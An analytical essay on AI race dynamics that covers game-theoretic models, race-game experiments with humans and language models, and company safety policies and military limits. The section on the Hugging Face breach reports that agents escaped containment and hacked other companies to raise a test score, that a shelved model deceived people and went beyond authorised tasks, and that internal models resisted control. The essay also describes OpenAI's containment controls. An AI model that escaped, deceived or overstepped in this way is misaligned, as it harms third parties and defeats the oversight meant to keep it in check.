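Companies hurry partly because they are competing for a commercial prize, and partly because each counts only its own loss, even though a catastrophe at one would wipe out all three. Removing the contest for the prize first would eliminate more than 90 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk. The share is smaller if the other cause is removed first, and the average over both orders is 65 per cent. That average falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent rather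 than 75.

In Gan's model, forcing each company to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, up from 5 per cent, would cut the risk only from 75 to 53.6 per cent if the companies kept racing. Slowing down helps far more because safety knowledge builds up over time and protects every later system. One company slowing down alone would achieve much less than a common rule, since its rivals would slow down only partially. Adding companies raises the total risk in the calibrated cases, even when each one does less research.

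One result supports openness, because if every company published each capability finding immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But real open releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach the hostile actors that governments are trying to keep behind.

### When two companies can restrain each other

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a related conflict in which a company can gain by deploying AI systems that nobody has properly checked, while everyone shares the risk. But if racing is dangerous enough, a side may prefer to slow down as long as the other does too. The race is then a coordination game, in which each side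 wants to do whatever the other does. Restraint in a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties or an enforceable deal, but in a coordination game each side mainly needs good reason to believe that the other will hold back.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how the same two companies could be in either situation. The two economists wrote it after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in September 2026. In their model, each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing exactly along the threshold carries no risk.

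In the simplest case, disaster occurs at a constant rate λ whenever capability is above the threshold. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and α is larger than β. Suppose both companies start at the threshold. If both race instead of pacing, each advances faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they risk disaster at rate λ. Both are therefore better off if both race than if both pace, as long as λ is below (1 − g)(α − β).

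If its rival will race regardless, a company that is ahead and slows to the pace of safety avoids the hazard for a while but gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. It therefore prefers to race as long as λ is below (1 − g)α. This cutoff is higher than the first, so there are three regions. Racing is the only equilibrium below the lower cutoff, racing and pacing are both equilibria between the two cutoffs, and pacing is the only equilibrium above the upper one.

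The table shows the effect of faster safety progress when α is 2, β is 1 and the hazard stays at 0.3.

| Speed of safety progress, g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Only racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Only pacing |

In the middle row, each company can promise to pace as long as the other does and to race forever if the other stops pacing. Both prefer pacing, but a company that expects its rival to race will race too.

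A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does patience, if the danger grows as the race goes on, because a patient company gives more weight to later dangers. Safety research that moves the threshold forward makes pacing more attractive, but if it only makes accidents above the threshold less likely, it could push the companies back towards racing by lowering the hazard.

Even in the pacing equilibrium, the leader races forever if safety starts very far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. The model is therefore less encouraging if today's frontier is already far beyond what safety research can handle. But the companies in the model care only about their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. Nobody has measured g or λ, so we don't know which region the real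 companies are in.

### What rivals can't see

Companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay L before a model becomes public. During the delay, a company can race while its rival thinks it is pacing, and it gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond. A longer delay therefore makes cheating more tempting.

With α at 2, β at 1, g at 0.5 and future profits discounted at a rate of 3, a hazard of 0.9 is near the top of the middle region. Pacing can hold there with a delay of up to 0.61, where 1 is the time a racing company takes to gain one unit of capability. With a hazard of 0.6, near the bottom of the region, the limit is only 0.09. Below the region, pacing fails however short the delay, and above it, pacing holds however long the delay. The economists suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies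 could shorten the delay by reporting on internal models.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two companies that cannot restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point. A company that stops then knows that its rival will see this and will no longer gain by continuing alone. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

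Even rational companies may race if each suspects that the other will never stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, but two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever when trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, the result depends on what each company expects, and better monitoring can at first make the outcome worse. Quicker detection reduces what each company loses by waiting for the other to stop first, so both may keep going. Only very fast detection makes stopping attractive again.

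Information has such different effects in these models because companies learn different things about their rivals. A follower that knows how capable its rival is can work out how much safety to give up to overtake it, while a company that knows whether its rival has slowed down can reward restraint. A report on a company's internal models usually gives competitors some of both kinds of information. Disclosure should therefore do more good when the companies already have some arrangement for holding back, and it may do harm when they don't.

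### When a shared catastrophe drops out of the decision

A higher risk of disaster encourages restraint in the models by Fudenberg and Koh. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that a bigger disaster does nothing to slow a race. Two countries or companies are competing to deploy a very powerful AI, and the winner takes everything. Let V be the value of a safe AI to the winner, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and D each side's loss in a catastrophe:

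Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player subtracts one from the other to decide whether to lead, and only πV − I remains. A player therefore wants to be first whenever πV is larger than I, whatever the size of D.

Suppose π is 0.8, V is 100, I is 20 and D is 1,000. The expected value is −140 for the leader and −200 for the follower, so each wants to lead, although both would have 0 if nobody deployed the AI. Each prefers leading to following whenever V is above 25, but deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when V is above 275. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If D doubles to 2,000, the lower limit stays at 25 and the upper limit rises to 525.

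Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to avoid the war, so the more destructive the war would be, the more reason it has to refrain. In the AI model, holding back does not prevent a catastrophe because the rival will deploy anyway.

The pressure is even stronger for a player that thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it puts the chance of a safe outcome at 0.8 for its own AI but only 0.6 for its rival's. Its expected result from following then drops from −200 to −400, while leading is still worth −140. Tan calls the difference a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. If the player is right about its rival, it has a good reason to go first. But both sides can believe they are the more careful one, and then both hurry. Safety improves with research time in this model, so hurrying makes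 either AI more dangerous.

A loss that falls only on the leader would not cancel out. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D would make the leader wait until deployment benefited the two sides combined, but accepts that nobody could put up enough money to cover global ruin. Guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize would also work, and with the numbers above that share would need to be about 48 per cent. Sabotage, as threatened in the MAIM proposal, would also fall on the leader alone, so a credible threat of it could create some of the caution that the risk of a shared catastrophe does not.

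### When states would choose to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead two rival states to stop developing superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses to concentrate on safety. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses can still win, and its AI is then safe. A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose C if the winner loses control.

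C measures how bad losing control is relative to how good a safe win is. Above one threshold of C, a state pauses if its rival does, and above a second, higher threshold, it pauses even if its rival races. The paper's formulas put these thresholds at about 1.6 and 8.9 when the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing even if the winner's AI is safe, and σ, the paper's measure of technological uncertainty, is 0.1. If C is 3, it falls between the thresholds, and the states are in a coordination game where both pause if they trust each other and otherwise both race.

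A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of a safe win, the first threshold falls to about 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2, which means more uncertainty about whether superintelligence is within reach, also lowers it to about 0.8, because a state gives up less by pausing when racing improves its chance of winning only a little.

A capability gap, however, can undo the agreement. If one state is ahead by 0.2 and the other settings keep their initial values, the follower will pause alongside the leader only once C reaches about 3.6. The leader will pause even against a racing rival once C passes about 1.4. With C at 3, the leader therefore pauses and the follower races, though two equal states could both pause. The follower usually loses, but it accepts the extra risk because it has so little chance of winning safely. In the two-team model by Armstrong and colleagues,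 a larger lead makes the winner safer, because the follower can no longer gain by cutting its own safety. So a long American lead might make American developers more careful and Chinese ones less so.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, citing open letters, opinion polls, summits and new AI safety institutes. These show that concern has spread, but none of them required a government to give up a possible military advantage, so they are weak evidence of how large C is for the US or Chinese government. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely.

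### Why the models disagree

The most important difference is in what the rival does when one side holds back. Tan assumes that the rival deploys anyway. Suppose instead there is a chance q that the rival holds back too, in which case both get 0. In the example with D at 1,000, waiting is worth −200(1 − q) and leading is still worth −140, so waiting is better once q is above 0.3. If D is 2,000, waiting is worth −400(1 − q) and leading −340, so q only has to exceed 0.15. The size of the catastrophe no longer cancels out, and a larger one now makes restraint easier.

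Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND reach a similar result in a model that Tan discusses: restraint is stable for both sides if the cost of losing control is larger than the advantage of going first. Tan answers that their model describes states deciding whether to start a race, while his describes one already under way. That distinction is fair, but a race can run for years before anyone is ready to deploy a decisive system. During those years, companies can slow down and see whether others follow, as they do in the models by Fudenberg and Koh. Tan's assumption fits the last weeks better, when a government believes its rival is about to finish. So the models may mostly describe different stages of one race, and an agreement would have to be in place before the last stage begins.

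The modellers also make different assumptions about how bad losing is compared with disaster. At maximum enmity, Armstrong and colleagues treat a rival's safe victory as exactly as bad as a disaster, so it is not surprising that their teams race. This corresponds to a C of 0 in the model by Roussel and colleagues when the winner takes everything. A government that thought extinction much worse than living under a rival's dominance would choose differently. That choice depends on its leaders' beliefs, which can change faster than the technology.

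The models also differ in whether players can avoid risk entirely. In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing removes all risk, as does staying at the threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's. Restraint would be worth less in both models if a paused company could still lose control of the AI systems it already has. In Tan's model, players can reduce the risk by waiting, but never to zero.

### People and language models in a race game

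Experiments can test whether people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

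From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, or the two players split the prize if they tied. A winner could then lose everything. The chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had played Unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for one who had played it less often.

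Two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59 points. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 points when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 when it was 60 per cent and 7 when it was 90 per cent. Both players would therefore do much better if both always chose Safe in the 60 and 90 per cent groups, but not in the 10 per cent group.

The researchers preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. People did not play Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. Among players who had just played Safe and were level with their opponent, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players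 who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Because the researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, another experiment needs to confirm them.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. They compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment.

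| Player | Share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, came between the other two Gemini models. The players also differed in ways the averages don't show. When the researchers sorted the sequences into eleven typical patterns, every pattern appeared among the humans, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, but it was nearly useless for predicting GPT-5-nano's moves.

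It isn't clear how well the language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17 per cent. A model that loses track of the race may play Unsafe for no strategic reason. The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs also changed with that number, so these races are a poor test of whether more competitors add danger.

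The game also leaves out the shared catastrophe that is central to most of the formal models. Only a winner can suffer the setback, so a player can avoid it by losing, whereas nobody could avoid a global disaster that way. The players also can't negotiate, inspect each other or sign an agreement. But the human results suggest that people respond to what a rival has just done. This response makes restraint possible in the models by Fudenberg and Koh, and it also makes racing spread.

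The language models responded most strongly to their instructions. In some races, Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing the company executive's attitude to risk. Changing that description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A government or company that asked such a model whether to race might therefore get an answer that reflects little more than the attitude to risk it had written into the prompt.

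## What competition has done to companies' safety and military limits

Game theory can show when companies would have reason to cut safety, but we have to look at their actions to learn whether they have. Even then, the role of competition is hard to judge, because a company may loosen a rule for reasons unrelated to its rivals, or blame its rivals for something it wanted to do anyway. For each change, it helps to ask what the company did, what reason it gave, and whether it would probably have done the same without a close competitor.

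### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. For example, once a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, under the policy the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

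Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do, and a more demanding set that the company recommends to the whole industry but will not commit to following alone. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepts that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

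In a post on the same day, Anthropic (2026) described three other difficulties. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

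Anthropic was blunter with journalists. One executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

Competition was therefore a stated reason, and probably a real one. Ambiguous tests and unavailable safeguards would also trouble a company with no rivals, but that company could wait and lose some revenue. If Anthropic waited, it could lose its place at the frontier.

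Earlier revisions to Anthropic's policy are harder to attribute to competition. In October 2024 Anthropic began to allow six months of improvements to a model between full evaluations, up from three, explaining that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards, it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats those safeguards had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that such thefts would not much affect the dangers in question. Both changes made the policy easier to satisfy, but Anthropic's explanations are plausible and don't mention competitors.

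In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. He thinks the *Wall Street Journal* oversimplified, but wasn't wrong, when it attributed the policy change to competitive pressure. The new policy does require more openness. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, for sufficiently capable models, let outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company criticise the report in public. But a report could show that safeguards are inadequate without obliging Anthropic to stop.

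Some evidence also suggests that competition spreads safety measures. Within months of Anthropic adopting its first safety framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and governments in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. Anthropic also built filters that block dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons, at what it considers a reasonable cost, and some other companies have introduced similar ones. Companies seem willing to copy their rivals' safeguards as long as they are fairly cheap.

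### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. An appendix to version 3.0 ties these promises to what its competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
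| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for the same cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, even though the formal models predict the greatest danger there. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave one competitor, xAI, an F for safety in July 2026. Anthropic has revised the policy three more times since February, most recently in May.

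The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* included a different kind of clause about rivals. It allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected competitive pressure, but it doesn't show that the company has given in to it. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

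Both companies consider the extra risk they would add when others are already taking risks. This makes some sense for misuse, because a terrorist who can get help from one company's model gains little from a second model that is no better. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce the risk from a company's own model. If two developers each run an independent 5 per cent risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.75 per cent.

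### Testing time and safety budgets

In the best-known report of shortened testing, the *Financial Times* wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its newest models from months to days. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release quickly, while OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. Both accounts could be true, because automation can speed up a fixed set of test questions, but people still need time to find dangers those questions don't cover.

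The figures on safety spending are even less conclusive. Parmy Olson's staff count and the Future of Life Institute's survey, both described earlier, allow a rough comparison between companies at one point in time. Showing that safety spending has eroded would require figures for the same company over several years, using the same definition of safety work.

Even then, the total and the share could move in opposite directions. If, for illustration, safety research took 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2023 and 1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, it would have received $43 million in all of 2023 and about $100 million in that single quarter. Its annual rate of spending would have risen more than ninefold while its share fell by nine-tenths. Anthropic could then accurately report an increase in safety spending while its critics accurately complained about the smaller share.

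If the share of staff working on safety fell, competition might be the cause, or a few safety teams might be able to serve a much larger company. One useful test would be whether the share falls when a rival catches up and recovers when the rival drops back. Headcounts from a single year can't show this, so they neither support nor refute the claim that competition has reduced safety spending.

### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's pauses

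The events of summer 2026 are less consistent with the erosion claim. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. The agents were acting on their own to raise their score in a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause its training.

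OpenAI paused work more than once that year. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the controls OpenAI has introduced. It now trains frontier models with no live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review each model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

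OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

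These decisions show that a company in a fierce race can stop for safety without waiting for its rivals, which is evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. But none of them delayed OpenAI for long. The September pause lasted eleven days, and the company had a newer model on sale about a month after the planned release of the one it shelved. A company that accepts delays this short may still be unwilling to pause for a year. Anthropic's old promise could have required a pause of unknown length, ending only when the safeguards were ready.

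OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to stop. Its agents had broken into other people's computers, so it faced angry victims, nervous customers and possible legal trouble, and even a company with no particular interest in safety might have paused. Anthropic was writing its rules for a situation where restraint is harder, because the danger is still a forecast and nobody outside the company has been hurt.

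The breach is not good evidence of erosion either. Haste may have contributed to the weak containment, but an unhurried laboratory could also have underestimated how well its agents could hack. The second escape is more worrying because a model got online again after OpenAI had already had one serious warning.

### Doubts inside the companies

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back,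 and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

The Axios report could support either side. Both companies were holding back models they could presumably have sold, which competition for customers alone would discourage. But they had also built systems that many of their employees did not trust, and the competition to build them had continued. "Many employees" could mean dozens or thousands, and Axios did not show that the doubters were a majority or worked on safety.

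Staff have been more explicit about competition in a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. "Pacing the Frontier" said that no individual company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported. The signatories know this pressure at first hand, but they were also arguing for government action, and the claim that no company can resist it helps their case. OpenAI's pauses suggest that a company can stop briefly on its own, though the claim could still hold for long pauses.

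Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies are partly to blame for the pressure. He told Axios that they had stalled meaningful regulation for years and could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. This criticism is harder to apply to Anthropic, which a federal court described as regularly advocating AI safety in public. The companies also differ in how much regulation they want, so it is unfair to blame them all equally.

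### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Military limits offer a better test of competition's effects, because the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon left a detailed public record. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains a mostly undisputed timeline.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used its models.

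In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

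On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

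The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, Axios reported.

Croxton (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the "supply-chain risk" label is more typically applied to companies suspected of links to hostile governments. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, justified it in a four-page memo that called Anthropic a "hostile party". He feared that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. He later testified that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to phone for permission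 whenever it needed an exception to the two limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

The government's concern is reasonable, because an officer who relies on a system needs to know that it will work, and a supplier that can veto its use makes that less certain. Thayer (2026) makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses.

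OpenAI's position is less fully documented. The company says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, while critics think its agreement with the Pentagon leaves many military uses open, including surveillance of American citizens. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement was "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken a customer from his company, which is a reason for some caution about his description. Outsiders can't easily settle the argument because they can't see what the Pentagon does with either company's models on classified networks.

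### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Testing could in principle have settled part of the dispute. If Amodei was right that Claude was unreliable, trials with realistic targets should have shown it. But a trial settles this only if people have first agreed how often a weapon may fail. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that governments have not set such thresholds for AI, and that developers have substituted weaker standards, citing an arms race with China as justification.

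They contrast this with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed limiting the risk from a reactor to about one death per 10,000 people a year, the level people accept from the hazards of ordinary life. He thought engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide how much to accept. He proposed this limit during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so geopolitical competition does not by itself prevent a country from setting strict limits.

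By that standard, Khlaaf and Myers West would have reason to criticise both sides in the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic was deciding as a private company which military uses were too risky, while Hegseth wanted to allow anything the law did not forbid, although no law set a failure rate for a language model in a weapon. In their paper, Khlaaf and Myers West mainly argue about how standards have weakened, and they do not measure how many accidents the weaker standards would cause. The weakening they describe would not show up in a company's safety budget, because a developer could spend more on testing every year while the standard its models had to meet kept getting vaguer.

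### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March 2026 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
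| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism and had little evidence of a sabotage risk | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse authorised work |
| Effect | This label and the wider boycott are illegal, but the Pentagon may choose another supplier | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government had largely dropped its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect. Lin noted that on 4 March, after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. She thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

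The appeals court gave the Pentagon more latitude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend Anthropic's supply chain risk label during the case, weighing the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI in wartime. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

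The government had raised the same fear in Lin's court, arguing that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behaviour in advance, but she found no basis for believing that the company would sabotage it. Such tampering is possible in principle, because a company that can't change a deployed model can still train the next one to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but it might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

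For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

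### Did the refusal limit military use?

If another supplier can step in at once, a refusal changes little except which company gets the contract. Hegseth made this point at the February meeting when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. The government did not dispute this account. The episode is the most direct link in this record between competition and a weaker limit on military AI, because the official who wanted the limit removed cited Anthropic's competitors as his reason for not needing the company.

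Competition makes it easier for a government to find a willing supplier. Suppose five American developers could each supply a suitable model, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing a particular use. All five would refuse only about 3 per cent of the time. Even if each had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the government would find a willing supplier in about two cases out of three. In practice, refusals aren't independent, since one can encourage others. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals case, but their employers remained free to sell.

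But the government acted as if Claude were hard to replace. It threatened to force Anthropic to supply the model, allowed six months for its removal and kept negotiating after the public break. By April 2026 the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, and White House officials were discussing further collaboration. Anthropic had bargaining power because the government badly wanted its model. Such power lasts only until a rival's model is good enough, so competition gradually weakens it even if the company never changes its limits.

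The two limits also differ in how much they could prevent. If Claude really was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, refusing that use withheld little useful capability, although it may have prevented a dangerous experiment. Many autonomous drones also don't need a frontier model. Refusing surveillance could prevent more, because language models are already good at sorting and summarising large amounts of text about people. If OpenAI's agreement permits what its critics say it does, switching suppliers may have undone most of the practical effect of Anthropic's refusal.

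Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the label. The injunctions limited the damage, and the dispute helped Claude rise to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. But a smaller company would have struggled to pay for the lawsuits or survive the uncertainty. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

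Hegseth gave his ultimatum on the same day Anthropic's new safety policy took effect. Within one week, the company gave up its unilateral promise to pause but stood by its unilateral refusal of the Pentagon's demands. The refusal put a lot of revenue at risk, but Anthropic could keep building models at full speed, whereas a long pause could have let its rivals overtake it. If this pattern is typical, competition weakens safety measures that take time more than those that mainly cost money, though one company's choices in one week are weak evidence for that. OpenAI's pauses in August and September were both short, which fits the pattern, but they don't show how long the company would have been willing to stop.

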